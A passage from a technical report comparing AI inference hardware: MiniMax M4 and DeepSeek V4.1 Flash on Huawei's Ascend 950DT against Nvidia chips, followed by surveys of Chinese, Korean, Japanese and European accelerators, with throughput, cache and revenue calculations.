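According to MiniMax's statement, the threefold figure compares M4's throughput on the 950DT with that of Kimi K3.1, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the GB300, at 100 tokens per second per user. That would put Kimi's throughput at about 530 tokens per second per GPU. "Matches" better describes how M4 compares with the other rivals in MiniMax's chart. 박 notes that M4's throughput falls below that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on the GB300 when each user gets more than about 130 tokens per second.

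The M4 figure is physically plausible. With two operations per active parameter, generating 1,589 tokens per second takes 0.21 PFLOPS, about a fifth of the 950DT's FP8 rating. In the 128-card example, reading the weights takes 5.4 milliseconds, less than the 10 milliseconds available for each token.

The comparison with Kimi is much weaker evidence about the chips. MiniMax measured M4 itself and took Kimi's result from SemiAnalysis, so the workloads and cache hit rates may differ. The quality of the tuning may also differ, because MiniMax designed M4 and its software together for hardware like the 950DT, whereas engines for Nvidia's chips had only recently begun to run Kimi K3, K3.1's predecessor, efficiently. doubleAI's threefold gain over vLLM on the same GPUs shows how much tuning alone can change a result.

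The figure of 1,589 tokens also excludes prefill, where the 950DT is weakest. MiniMax points out that the chip has only 13% of the GB300's computing power, which matches the two chips' FP4 ratings. Rebuilding a lost cache for a 100,000-token M4 session would take about 13 quadrillion operations. One 950DT would need at least 13 seconds for this at its full FP8 rating, compared with 2.6 seconds for one GB300 GPU. Cheap SSD storage makes such losses rarer because operators can keep caches longer, but new files and tool results still need prefill.

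M4 did not obviously gain its speed by giving worse answers than Kimi. In MiniMax's own table, M4 leads all open-weight models on 27 of 30 benchmarks and Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on the other three, though some scores come from different test conditions. M4 is well behind the best US models on long software tasks, scoring 44.0 on SWE-Marathon compared with 73.3 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

However, Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* reports that M4 generated 143 million tokens in the firm's standard evaluation, twice the median of comparable models. M4 took 16.9 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12.9. If a rival needs half as many tokens for the same job, M4 needs twice the throughput to finish as many jobs per hour. Throughput per chip therefore overstates how much work an M4 system does.

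The same tests measured an output speed of 146 tokens per second from MiniMax's own service, so M4 is fast enough for interactive agents. MiniMax uses several kinds of chips, and the tests don't show which ones generated the tokens. At that speed, M4 on the 950DT falls behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on the GB300. If the service runs on the 950DT, MiniMax is accepting lower throughput per chip to provide faster responses.

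### What the same design would gain on Nvidia

A fair comparison of the two chips would require running M4 on both, but nobody had published a result for M4 on Nvidia hardware by early December. Only MiniMax offered the model, because it had not yet released the weights. It planned to release them within weeks, according to 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

The GB300 has twice the memory and bandwidth of the 950DT. If memory limits M4's decode speed on both chips, then as a rough estimate the GB300 should produce at least twice as many tokens, or about 3,200 per second. That would be six times Kimi's throughput on the same GPU. The model, its software and the test conditions would then account for a sixfold advantage, which the 950DT's lower throughput would halve to the threefold lead.

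The gap between the chips could be even wider for an efficient model. Sparse attention and shared caches reduce the data each token needs, so computing speed becomes a more important limit, and the GB300 computes five to seven times as fast as the 950DT. But the SSD system should help the 950DT more, because the 950DT has less HBM.

Earlier MiniMax models already benefit from US hardware. M3 uses the first version of MiniMax's sparse attention. NVIDIA's *Deploy Long-Context Reasoning and Agentic Workflows with MiniMax M3* reports that with a million tokens of context, M3 needs a twentieth of its predecessor's computation per token, and that it decodes 15 times faster. NVIDIA also reports that the newest Blackwell chips run M3 with up to ten times the throughput of Hopper, partly because of 4-bit arithmetic.

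US hardware also gains support for such designs quickly. When MiniMax released M3.1-Flash in October 2026, vLLM (2026) supported it from the first day on Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin GPUs and AMD's MI350 series, with attention kernels optimised for Blackwell. If M4's weights get the same first-day support, Ascend's advantage from having the model first may last only a few weeks.

MiniMax may still have good reason to use Ascend. A Chinese company that can't buy enough GB300s needs a model that runs well on the chips it can get, even if the same model would run faster on Nvidia's. For a buyer who can choose either chip, M4 is a reason to choose an efficient model. Whether to choose the 950DT depends on its price, availability and results with the same model.

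## DeepSeek's published production results on Ascend 950DT

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published speed and revenue figures for running V4.1 Flash on both Ascend and a rival platform, along with the code it uses on Huawei's 950DT. Because the model is the same on both platforms, these figures allow a closer comparison than MiniMax's, which compared its M4 on Ascend with other companies' models on Nvidia.

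The code is part of DeepInfer, DeepSeek's inference engine. DeepSeek first released it on October 20 for Nvidia and Ascend chips, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源推理框架DeepInfer，兼容英伟达与昇腾，为V4.1 Flash提供高吞吐低延迟服务* (2026) reports. On the Ascend 950, that version ran only offline batches, and its performance charts covered only Nvidia chips, according to a note by the brokerage Huatai Securities in 东方财富网's *华泰证券：DeepSeek昇腾推理进入规模化应用 关注国产推理算力及配套软件生态* (2026). The December release added charts for Ascend and improved the kernels, communication, memory management and scheduling. With asynchronous scheduling, for example, the CPU prepares the next step while the accelerator works on the current one.

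DeepSeek says in its announcement, reprinted in 金融界's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), that Ascend's latency and economics are in the top tier worldwide. Its figures support the latency claim, but each Ascend card handles far fewer tokens than a competitor's card.

### Two hours of live traffic

The figures come from a two-hour window, 16:00 to 18:00 on December 1, according to 大G看科技's *DeepSeek：昇腾每小时118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that requests averaged 98,440 input tokens, 97.2% of which came from the cache. The median time to first token was 277 milliseconds, and 90% of requests received it within 459 milliseconds. Each stream then produced 137.9 output tokens per second.

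An average request therefore contained about 2,760 new tokens, close to the 2,500 per turn in the forty-turn task described earlier. At these speeds, the user would wait 156 seconds during that task, compared with 450 seconds at the rates estimated for OpenAI's Codex. So Ascend can run an agent fast enough for a developer who is waiting for the result, although these times are not a comparison of the hardware, because the two services run different models.

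DeepSeek compared the 950DT with a "competitor" that it did not name:

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Competitor | Ascend relative to competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to first token, live | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer |
| New input tokens per second per card, live | 26,030 | About 78,000 | 33% |
| Output speed per user, offline at low load | 332 tokens per second | 352 tokens per second | 94% |
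| Revenue per card-hour | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 37% |

In live decode, each Ascend card produced 42% as many tokens as a competitor card, so an operator needs two to three times as many Ascend cards for the same traffic. The competitor also produces the first token faster, but this would save a user only three seconds over the forty turns.

### The unnamed competitor

The competitor is probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, points out that DeepInfer's hardware requirements list only the Ascend 950 and Nvidia's SM100, the code name for the computing units in the B200 and GB200. DeepSeek's published speeds for its FlashMLA attention kernels are 1,350 TFLOPS in prefill and 1,024 in decode on the B200, and 425 and 372 on the Ascend 950. The Ascend speeds are 31% and 36% of the B200's, close to the ratios in the live service.

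If the competitor is one of these two, DeepSeek compared Ascend with US hardware that is no longer the newest. The 950DT would probably look weaker against a GB300 or Rubin system than it does in DeepSeek's table.

The kernel figures also indicate how much Ascend can still improve. 赵 reports that an update in late November brought the Ascend kernels to 98.5% of the chip's maximum computing speed in prefill and 86.1% in decode. Dividing the measured speeds by these percentages gives a maximum of about 432 TFLOPS in both cases. DeepSeek can therefore gain almost nothing more from its prefill attention kernel on this chip, though it may still find savings elsewhere.

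### Why the gap grows with the number of users

DeepSeek's offline decode tests used the same settings on both platforms. Sixty-four accelerators shared one copy of the model, each session had a context of 130,000 tokens, and speculative decoding drafted three tokens at a time, with 75% accepted. DeepSeek published the results as charts. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* estimated the throughput values below from those charts, treating the competing platform as a B200. Dividing throughput by the number of users gives the approximate speeds per user.

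| Users per card | Ascend, tokens per second per card | B200, tokens per second per card | Ascend as share of B200 | Ascend speed per user | B200 speed per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | 338 | 363 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% | 294 | 350 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | 213 | 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | 131 | 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% | 71 | 186 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% | 39 | 108 |

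With eight users per card, each user waits about 3 milliseconds per output token on either chip. Much of that time goes to work that hardly depends on the number of users, such as reading weights and exchanging data between cards. Each additional user adds to the wait, by about three times as much on Ascend as on the B200. Going from 128 to 256 users adds 11.9 milliseconds per token on Ascend and 3.9 on the B200. The fixed work takes about as long on both chips, so the difference shows mainly at high load, when the additional users account for most of the wait.

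Memory bandwidth cannot explain the threefold difference, because the B200 has only twice the 950DT's bandwidth. 钛媒体 attributes the difference to bandwidth because each step has to read the caches of more users, but V4.1 Flash has a very small cache. A session of 130,000 tokens has a main cache of about 116 MB, which the 950DT can read in 0.03 milliseconds. But each additional user lengthens a pass through the model by about 0.28 milliseconds, assuming that a pass yields three tokens.

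Arithmetic explains more of the additional time. In each pass, the model checks three drafted tokens and calculates one more, which takes about 128 billion operations per user. 钛媒体 lists the card's FP8 speed as 804 TFLOPS, below the 1 PFLOPS in Huawei's roadmap. At 804 TFLOPS, the operations take at least 0.16 milliseconds per user, more than half of the additional time. For a model with such a small cache, Ascend's slow arithmetic therefore limits decode as well as prefill once a card has many users.

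When users get the same speed on both chips, an Ascend card's throughput is about a third of a B200's. Interpolating between the points in the table shows that an Ascend card with 16, 32 or 64 users gives each of them about the same speed as a B200 with 50, 100 or 200. DeepSeek's 94% figure is accurate for single-user speed at low load, but an operator who promised that speed to every user would still need around three times as many Ascend cards as B200s.

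DeepSeek did not publish how many users shared each card in the live service. On the Ascend chart, 137.9 tokens per second is roughly 60 users per card. The live decode ratio of 42% is higher than a third, which would make sense if users got faster output on the competitor's hardware than on Ascend.

### A steadier gap in prefill

In prefill, Ascend's throughput stayed at about 37% of the B200's as load increased. When DeepSeek raised the number of tokens each card processes at once from 8,192 to 32,768, Ascend's throughput rose from 29,900 to 31,900 tokens per second and the B200's rose from 79,500 to 87,500.

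The 950DT's rated FP8 speed is only 18% of the B200's, but its relative throughput is higher than that because it uses a larger share of its rated speed. V4.1 Flash needs about 16 billion operations per token in prefill, not counting attention. The live rates therefore work out to 0.42 PFLOPS on the 950DT, about half its rating, and 1.25 PFLOPS on the competitor, about 28% of a B200's rating.

Part of the reason is that DeepSeek did not tune prefill purely for throughput. According to 钛媒体, DeepSeek's documentation recommends spreading the experts over as few cards as memory allows in prefill, between two and eight, because communication between cards takes time. Decode benefits from a wider spread, and 64 cards outperformed eight at every load DeepSeek tested. If engineers can use more of the B200's speed in prefill, the gap could widen again.

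### How the cache multiplies throughput

An Ascend prefill card can process 26,030 new tokens per second at full load. Only 2.8% of the input is new, so the total input it can handle is

26,030 ÷ (1 − 0.972) ≈ 929,600 tokens per second

The other 903,600 tokens come from the cache, so the total of 929,600 tokens per second reflects users' behaviour and DeepSeek's storage as much as the chip.

The same division gives the throughput at lower hit rates, as long as prefill remains the bottleneck. The last column uses the off-peak DeepSeek prices that 大G看科技 reports, which are 1 yuan per million new input tokens and 0.02 yuan per million cached ones.

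| Cache hit rate | Total input tokens per second per card | Requests of 98,440 tokens per second | Input revenue per hour at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.2% | 929,600 | 9.4 | 158.8 yuan |
| 90% | 260,300 | 2.6 | 110.6 yuan |
| 80% | 130,150 | 1.3 | 101.2 yuan |
| No cache | 26,030 | 0.26 | 93.7 yuan |

For the same traffic, the operator would need 3.6 times as many prefill cards at a 90% hit rate as at the published rate, and 7.1 times as many at 80%. 钛媒体 puts DeepSeek's total traffic at 155 trillion tokens a day. If all of it were input to V4.1 Flash on Ascend cards running at 80% of capacity, DeepSeek would need about 2,400 prefill cards at the published hit rate and 17,000 at an 80% hit rate.

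When the cache hit rate falls, the operator's revenue falls much less than its throughput, because new tokens cost customers 50 times as much as cached ones. Customers bear most of the loss: the input of an average request costs them 0.0047 yuan at the published hit rate of 97.2% and 0.021 yuan at 80%. They would also wait longer, because one card working at its full rate needs 0.11 seconds to process the new tokens in an average request at the published hit rate and 0.76 seconds at 80%. The median delay of 0.277 seconds would therefore be hard to maintain without splitting requests over several cards.

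A low cache hit rate would hurt performance on the B200 too, but the Ascend 950DT would probably fall further behind. Prefill would make up more of the work, and a 950DT does only 33% as much prefill as a B200, compared with 42% as much decode.

DeepSeek's high cache hit rate depends on how long it stores caches. 钛媒体 cites a technical article in which DeepSeek says it keeps most cached blocks for three to seven days. It keeps a separate cache for the most recent part of the context for only about three minutes. A hit rate of 97.2% is realistic for coding agents, judging by the Claude Code and Codex logs discussed earlier. At a hit rate of 27%, the rate for Microsoft's enterprise chat product, an Ascend prefill card would handle about 35,700 input tokens per second, less than a twentieth of the published total.

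### Revenue per card-hour

Assuming an 80% load and off-peak prices, DeepSeek calculated that an Ascend card would earn 117.9 yuan an hour and a competitor card 318.1 yuan. These amounts are revenue from tokens, before the costs of cards, electricity, buildings and staff.

The calculation assumes this load rather than using a measurement from the two hours. The Huatai note on 东方财富网 applies it to prefill specifically. Using off-peak prices is conservative because the snapshot falls within DeepSeek's peak hours, when it charges twice as much. At peak prices, the same throughput would bring in 235.8 yuan for Ascend and 636.2 yuan for the competitor. Ascend's revenue would remain 37% of the competitor's whatever DeepSeek charged.

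大G看科技 tries to reconstruct DeepSeek's revenue figure of 117.9 yuan from the prefill figures. In an hour at full load, a card can process 93.7 million new tokens, worth 93.7 yuan, while the cache supplies another 3.25 billion, worth 65.1 yuan. The total is 158.8 yuan, but 80% of that is 127 yuan, not 117.9. The calculation also omits what customers pay for output and counts only prefill cards, although the service needs decode cards too. It helps explain how caching affects revenue, but it does not explain DeepSeek's figure. 大G看科技 also says new tokens account for 59% of the 117.9 yuan, but that share applies only to the 158.8 yuan of input revenue.

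Two articles from 中财网 misread Ascend's lower hourly revenue per card as a cost advantage. *DeepSeek开源昇腾代码 国产算力迈入经济性时代* (2026) gives 117.9 yuan as the hourly cost of an Ascend card, "only" 37% of the B200's. *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026) correctly calls the amounts revenue but still treats the lower one as a cost advantage. Lower revenue is a disadvantage, and on DeepSeek's figures an Ascend card earns more per yuan spent than a B200 only if it costs less than 37% as much to own and run.

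### What one model, one operator and two hours can show

DeepSeek has an interest in making Ascend look good, but it also earns money from the competitor's cards and has tuned its software for them. If it only wanted to advertise Huawei's chips, it would have had little reason to publish results that put them at a threefold disadvantage.

Two hours is long enough to measure ordinary latency. Even at a tenth of its capacity, a single prefill card would handle about 6,800 requests in that time, so a few unusual requests could not distort the median. It is too short to measure reliability, however, because at the failure rate of Meta's training cluster, mentioned earlier, a group of 64 cards would have about a 0.3% chance of an interruption in two hours. A useful reliability test would run for months and measure how many sessions lost their caches, how long recovery took, and how often the service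 was unavailable.

It would also have to include the busiest periods. The snapshot comes from peak-price hours, but the published figures don't show how close the machines were to their limit. DeepSeek could raise the traffic on a group of cards until delays became unacceptable, and report the 99th percentile of the delay before a response begins as well as the 90th. With a 90th percentile of 459 milliseconds, about four responses in a forty-turn task would take longer than that to begin. Delays of one second would be harmless, but delays of thirty seconds would be a serious problem.

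V4.1 Flash suits Ascend especially well because it uses few parameters per token and has a very small cache. MiniMax's M4, which uses about four times as many parameters per token, provides some evidence on larger models. At 100 tokens per second per user, V4.1 Flash would reach about 8,700 tokens per second per card on DeepSeek's chart, while Downing reports 1,589 for M4. Ascend can therefore serve a larger model at interactive speeds, but with less than a fifth of V4.1 Flash's throughput. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on both platforms would be a better test, because it has almost three times as many parameters as V4.1 Flash and results for it on US systems already exist.

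An operator could easily test the effect of less cache reuse by replaying the same requests with part of the cache discarded, and measuring latency and throughput at hit rates of 90%, 80% and 27%. This would show whether prefill becomes the bottleneck, and how well the operator can move cards from decode to prefill when the traffic changes.

The service itself may be the hardest result to reproduce. 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) reports that other Chinese companies can use the code to run DeepSeek's model at the same quality on their own Ascend cards. According to TechNode, the code has an Apache 2.0 licence, so they can also change it and use it commercially. However, the public version offers only offline inference. To serve users, a company has to add a system for storing caches, separate its prefill and decode servers, and distribute requests among copies of the model.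 An agent service depends on these parts for its high cache hit rate.

The public calculation code is closer to what DeepSeek uses. 钛媒体 reports that it lacks a hand-tuned part of FlashMLA, and that this omission slows the complete system by at most 5%. But few other companies could have written this code. Shan and Patel argue that Huawei and DeepSeek each supply what the other lacks, since Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips on and DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs. An operator running a different model would benefit less from DeepSeek's engineering and might have to do much of the tuning itself.

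The most informative next result would therefore come from a company that did not help develop the chip, the model or DeepInfer. It would install the public code on Ascend cards it had bought, connect its own cache storage and router, and publish the cache hit rate, latency and throughput for its own customers' agents.

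## Other accelerators from China, South Korea and Japan

Chinese companies can rent Alibaba's accelerator in units of 64 connected cards, and Korean companies can rent FuriosaAI's through Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services arm. Other Asian designers have demonstrated or announced fast chips, but it is often unclear whether paying customers use them to run large language models.

Independent comparisons are rare, and most published speeds come from the companies that designed the chips. Neither the InferenceX chip list nor the AA-AgentPerf launch results included any of these accelerators, and Usami and colleagues note that the language-model entries in MLPerf Inference v5.1 were largely limited to Nvidia and AMD.

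| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Largest connected system | Use | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhenwu M890 | 144 GB | 128 chips | Serves Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max in China | Relative gains only |
| Iluvatar Tiangai 300 | 144 GB | No figure given | Demonstrated in October 2026 | 1.05 times the H200's throughput per card |
| FuriosaAI RNGD | 48 GB | 8-card server | Commercial services in South Korea | 60 tokens per second for one user, on four cards |

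### Alibaba's Zhenwu M890

T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, launched the M890 in May 2026. Alibaba Cloud began renting it out in August, starting with its data centre in Ulanqab, in northern China. According to TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud makes its M890 AI supernode available in China* (2026), Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max were already providing services on it. The M890 therefore runs very large mixture-of-experts models for outside users, which many challengers to Nvidia have not done.

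Alibaba Cloud's Zhenwu M890 supernode instance has 64 cards with 9,216 GB of memory in total. In *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线，64 卡可承载十万亿参数大模型*, 钟 (2026) reports that PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang run on T-Head's SAIL software without changes to the customer's code. As with Huawei's torch_npu, code that runs unchanged may still run slowly.

The M890's strength is its memory. A 64-card unit has 9.2 TB, which leaves 7.8 TB for caches after loading Kimi K3's 1.4 TB of 4-bit weights. Alibaba says the unit can run models with up to ten trillion parameters. A model that size would fit with 4-bit weights, which would take up 5 TB, but not with 8-bit weights, which would take up 10 TB.

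The chip is slower than the H200 at arithmetic, which matters mainly for prefill. Peddie's *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative* lists its speed as 0.6 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, about 60% of the H200's rating. An analyst quoted in *Alibaba Unveils AI Chip in Bid to Counter Nvidia* calls it a "believable replacement" within China even though it may not match the H200's processing power.

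Its links carry 800 GB per second per card, compared with 2 TB per second for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Moving the 32.8 GB cache of a long Llama session would take at least 41 milliseconds, which is short enough for a quick first token. Alibaba says the delay between cards is under 150 nanoseconds, so the 320 exchanges per token in Erdil's Llama example would take 0.05 milliseconds at best.

Alibaba's performance claims for the M890 are all relative. *阿里云发布灵骏真武M890超节点，支持64卡互联与十万亿参数MoE推理* (钟, 2026) reports about 35% lower latency than conventional clusters of separate machines and about twice the throughput of conventional systems. 0dev's *Alibaba Cloud's Zhenwu M890 Supernode Runs 2.4-Trillion-Parameter Qwen3.8 Model* repeats a claim of up to 1.5 times better performance for agents. The claims don't include the number of tokens per second or the model used in the comparison, so a buyer cannot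 use them to compare the M890 with Nvidia's chips.

MiniMax could fill this gap because it has deployed M4 on both the M890 and the 950DT, but 东方财富网 gives a throughput figure only for the 950DT. Both chips have 144 GB of memory, so the same number of either would hold M4's weights and caches equally well. A result for the M890 would show how much its slower links matter.

Alibaba had delivered 560,000 Zhenwu chips of all models by the day it unveiled the M890, according to NDTV's *Alibaba’s New AI Chip Adds Another Option To China’s Domestic Alternatives*, so most of them must be older models. Peddie's statement that 560,000 units are already "out the door" can therefore make the M890 look more widespread than it is. The 560,000 chips went to more than 400 customers, which is good evidence that Alibaba can support outside users.

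Alibaba's 128-chip system is also for Chinese enterprises, which use it through the company's model platform. Alibaba plans to offer the 64-card units in more regions, but has not shown that foreign customers can rent them. According to TrendForce, the next chip, the V900, is due in the third quarter of 2027 with 216 GB of memory and three times the M890's performance. If the tripling applies to 16-bit arithmetic, the V900 would reach 1.8 PFLOPS, below the 2.25 PFLOPS of Nvidia's B200, which was on sale well before the M890.

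### The Tiangai 300 against Nvidia's H200

Iluvatar CoreX, a GPU designer in Shanghai, compared its Tiangai 300 with an H200 in front of journalists in late October 2026. 雷峰网's *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？* describes the demonstration and two sets of results the company presented with it.

Earlier in the year, an unnamed third party tested the Tiangai 300 on four models in three scenarios. With prefill and decode on separate servers, the chip had 1.05 times the H200's end-to-end throughput per card. The figures closest to agent work come from Iluvatar's own laboratory. With GLM-5.3 and 64,000-token contexts, the chip had 1.15 times the H200's throughput at the same quality of service per user. In agent tests with contexts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, it produced its first token 10% to 30% sooner than the H200.

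These tests are useful because GLM-5.3 is a large, recent mixture-of-experts model and the contexts are as long as those of real coding agents. The shorter wait would matter on a busy system. Over the forty-turn task, the Tiangai 300 would save between 20 and 60 seconds if the H200 takes five seconds to produce a first token, but at most four seconds if the H200 takes 0.3 seconds.

But software updates alone often change throughput by far more than 5%, so the result could depend on which engine the testers used on the H200 and how well they tuned it. The reported results also omit tokens per second, cache hit rate, power consumption and price. 雷峰网 concludes that customers still need to compare how many requests each system handles at the same response time, how it performs in continuous operation, and what it costs to run.

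The H200 is also an old chip to compare against, two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. The GB300 has up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt, and each GB300 GPU can draw twice as much power. At the point most favourable to Nvidia, the gap per card could therefore be close to 30 times.

Public results also show how high the standard for fast agents has become. In SemiAnalysis' agent test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the GB300 handles 63,340 tokens per second per chip when each user receives 96 tokens per second. At 160 tokens per second per user, it handles 10,140, and at 224, it handles 4,669. The H200 has no result at any of these speeds. A chip that matches the H200 could still suit overnight jobs.

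Iluvatar could settle much of the uncertainty by running AgentX. SemiAnalysis already uses it to compare the GB300 with the H200 on GLM-5.3, the model in Iluvatar's laboratory test.

Iluvatar also demonstrated a system in which its Tiangai 300 GPU handles prefill and the attention calculations in decode, while another company's accelerator runs the experts. The chips exchange intermediate results as they generate each token. Iluvatar says this division of work cuts decode latency by 60%, which would make each user's output 2.5 times as fast. Whether it also lowers the cost per token depends on how many additional chips the system needs.

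Iluvatar says it has more than 380 customers, but that figure covers its whole business. It estimates that customers can usually move an application to its chips within hours and then tune it in several days to a week. 雷峰网 names no customer that runs agents on the Tiangai 300, so for now the chip counts as a promising demonstration.

### Baidu's Kunlun and Cambricon

Baidu has used its Kunlun chips on a large scale for longer. In April 2025 it announced that it had started a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun P800 chips. That November it announced the M100, an inference chip, and systems of 256 and 512 connected chips planned for 2026. However, a cluster's size does not show how quickly it serves agents, and operators can use the same chips for training.

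Cambricon, a chip designer in Beijing, provides stronger evidence on software. In September 2025, on the day DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Cambricon released code for running the model with its own version of vLLM. Its engineers can evidently quickly adapt a large mixture-of-experts model with sparse attention. Other companies would still have to find out how many users each card can serve.

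*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) cites Cambricon's MLU290 and MLU370 and a paper on Baidu's 14-nanometre Kunlun chip, but these chips are too old to show how well either company's current products handle agents. A useful comparison would require Baidu or Cambricon to publish production figures like those DeepSeek has published for Ascend.

### FuriosaAI's RNGD

FuriosaAI, a company in Seoul, designed its RNGD accelerator for data centres with limited power. According to ServerNews' *Южнокорейский разработчик ИИ-ускорителей FuriosaAI привлёк $620 млн при оценке $2,9 млрд* (2026), each card has 48 GB of HBM3 memory with a bandwidth of 1.5 TB per second and performs 512 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second. Eight cards fit in an air-cooled server that draws about 3 kilowatts.

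FuriosaAI's RNGD chip has been in mass production since January 2026. Samsung SDS and LG AI Research use it in commercial services, according to *퓨리오사AI, 싱가포르 법인 설립…RNGD 아태 공략 본격화* (권, 2026). Samsung SDS also began renting it to cloud customers in August, according to *Samsung запустила в Южной Корее NPUaaS на базе ИИ-ускорителей FuriosaAI RNGD* (ServerNews, 2026).

On paper, an eight-card server is closer to one of Nvidia's latest GPUs than to one of its servers:

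| | Eight RNGD cards | One GB300 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 384 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 12 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| 8-bit computing speed | 4.1 quadrillion operations per second | 5 quadrillion operations per second |
| Llama 3 70B sessions of 100,000 tokens that fit | 9 | 6 |

The RNGD cards would have to exchange results through PCIe 5.0 slots, which carry about 64 GB per second in each direction, far less than the links between Nvidia's GPUs. Communication would be slower still for models that need more than one server, because tokens would also have to cross an ordinary network to reach their experts. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would need two servers and MiniMax M4 would need eight.

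The best-documented speed is for a smaller model. In a test that FuriosaAI published in July 2025, LG AI Research ran its 32-billion-parameter EXAONE model on four cards. A single user received 60 tokens per second with a 4,000-token context and 50 with 32,000. Both speeds are fast enough for an agent, but even the longer context is less than half the median context length of a Copilot call. The test also did not show what happens when many users share the cards.

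FuriosaAI also claims that RNGD serves twice as many users per kilowatt as a leading rival card (Rojas, 2026, *A Seoul chip startup closed a $620 million round this fall*). The RNGD server has about 8% more bandwidth and 45% more memory per kilowatt than a B200 system that uses 2.17 kilowatts per GPU. Neither advantage alone would double the number of users. A twofold lead is easier to achieve over an older card, or with a model that suits RNGD particularly well.

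권 (2026), in *[AI프리즘] 에퀴닉스·퓨리오사AI, 유럽 소버린 AI 노린다* reports that FuriosaAI has placed a server in a Lisbon data centre run by the US company Equinix, as its first base in Europe. European customers could test their own agents there and learn more than they would from the specifications, but one server is not yet a large-scale commercial service.

### Rebellions and Preferred Networks

In August 2025, Rebellions, another South Korean company, presented a chip with more memory, the Rebel-Quad. It has 144 GB of HBM3E, a bandwidth of 4.8 TB per second and an FP8 speed of 2 PFLOPS, all close to the H200's ratings. Because its bandwidth is higher than the 950DT's, its decode ceiling for a single short request to Llama 3 70B, with one byte per weight, would be 69 tokens per second, compared with 57 on the 950DT. Rebellions would need to publish tests with long contexts and many users to show how much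 of that speed its software can deliver.

Japan's Preferred Networks is a less direct competitor. It has rented out its MN-Core 2 accelerator through its own cloud since 2024, but it designed a different chip, the MN-Core L1000, for language models. The L1000 stacks memory on top of the processor to speed up decode. The company announced the chip in November 2024 and planned to deliver it in 2026, so the announcement doesn't show that it is used in production.

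### Who makes the chips and their memory

A company that replaces Nvidia's GPUs with FuriosaAI's RNGD, a Korean accelerator, still depends on Nvidia's suppliers. TSMC makes the chip and SK Hynix supplies its memory, so FuriosaAI competes with much larger customers for manufacturing capacity and memory. It planned to ship 20,000 cards in 2026 and more than 40,000 in 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *FuriosaAI's $620M Bet* (2026). Together, the 2026 cards would have as much memory bandwidth as 3,750 GB300 GPUs, or about 52 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. That is enough to run many companies' internal agents, but small for a national cloud service.

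FuriosaAI raised $620 million in October 2026 from investors including South Korea's National Growth Fund (FuriosaAI, 2026). The money can help it order chips earlier but cannot increase the supply of HBM. Its next accelerator, a 2-nanometre chip developed with Broadcom, will also depend on a US company.

Rebellions' supply chain is more Korean than RNGD's, because Samsung makes both the Rebel-Quad's processor and its memory. A buyer worried about a disruption in Taiwan might therefore prefer the Rebel-Quad. Preferred Networks also chose Samsung when it ordered a 2-nanometre AI chip in 2024. But chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea use US equipment and design software, so buying from Samsung does not remove US influence.

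Chinese designers have fewer suppliers to choose from. Samsung made Baidu's first Kunlun chip, but US rules introduced in late 2024 and early 2025 restricted advanced foundry services for Chinese AI chips and sales of HBM to China. Designers affected by these rules must use Chinese factories, Chinese memory or parts they bought earlier. This makes them less dependent on foreign suppliers in the long run, but limits how many chips they can deliver in the meantime.

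The legal risk for foreign buyers also differs, because BIS's 2025 warning covered advanced Chinese AI chips in general but not Korean or Japanese accelerators. A European company could not avoid the warning by choosing an M890 instead of an Ascend. RNGD is legally easier for it to adopt, although there is much better evidence that the M890 can run the largest models.

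## European accelerators and the systems Europe installs

As of December 2026, a European company that wants to avoid both US and Chinese chips can buy Europa, an accelerator designed by the Dutch company Axelera AI. However, Europa's memory is too slow for large agents. European designs better suited to them have not yet reached the market, and Europe is meanwhile installing thousands of Nvidia GPUs.

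### From design to product

After a chip designer sends a finished design to a foundry, a step called tape-out, engineers test the first samples and server makers build machines around the chip. SiPearl, a French designer, switched on the first sample of its Rhea1 processor on May 13, 2026 and began deliveries in September. It scheduled general availability for the end of the year, five years later than first planned, according to heise online's *Europe's "most complex server processor" is running* (2026).

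| Chip | Purpose | Memory | Foundry | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelera Europa | Inference at the edge and in company servers | Up to 64 GB, 200 GB/s | Samsung, 5 nm | On sale since September |
| SiPearl Rhea1 | General-purpose CPU | 64 GB of HBM2E, plus DDR5 | TSMC, 6 nm | First deliveries |
| VSORA Jotunn8 | Data-centre inference | HBM3E, capacity not given | TSMC, 5 nm | Taped out in October 2025 |
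| Semidynamics accelerator | Inference in large connected racks | Not given | TSMC, 3 nm | Chip taped out, rack in development |
| Axelera Titania | Inference in air-cooled racks | Not given | Not given | Design, with production planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Fractile's first chip | Data-centre inference | On the chip itself | Not given | Tape-out planned for the second half of 2026, sales for 2027 |

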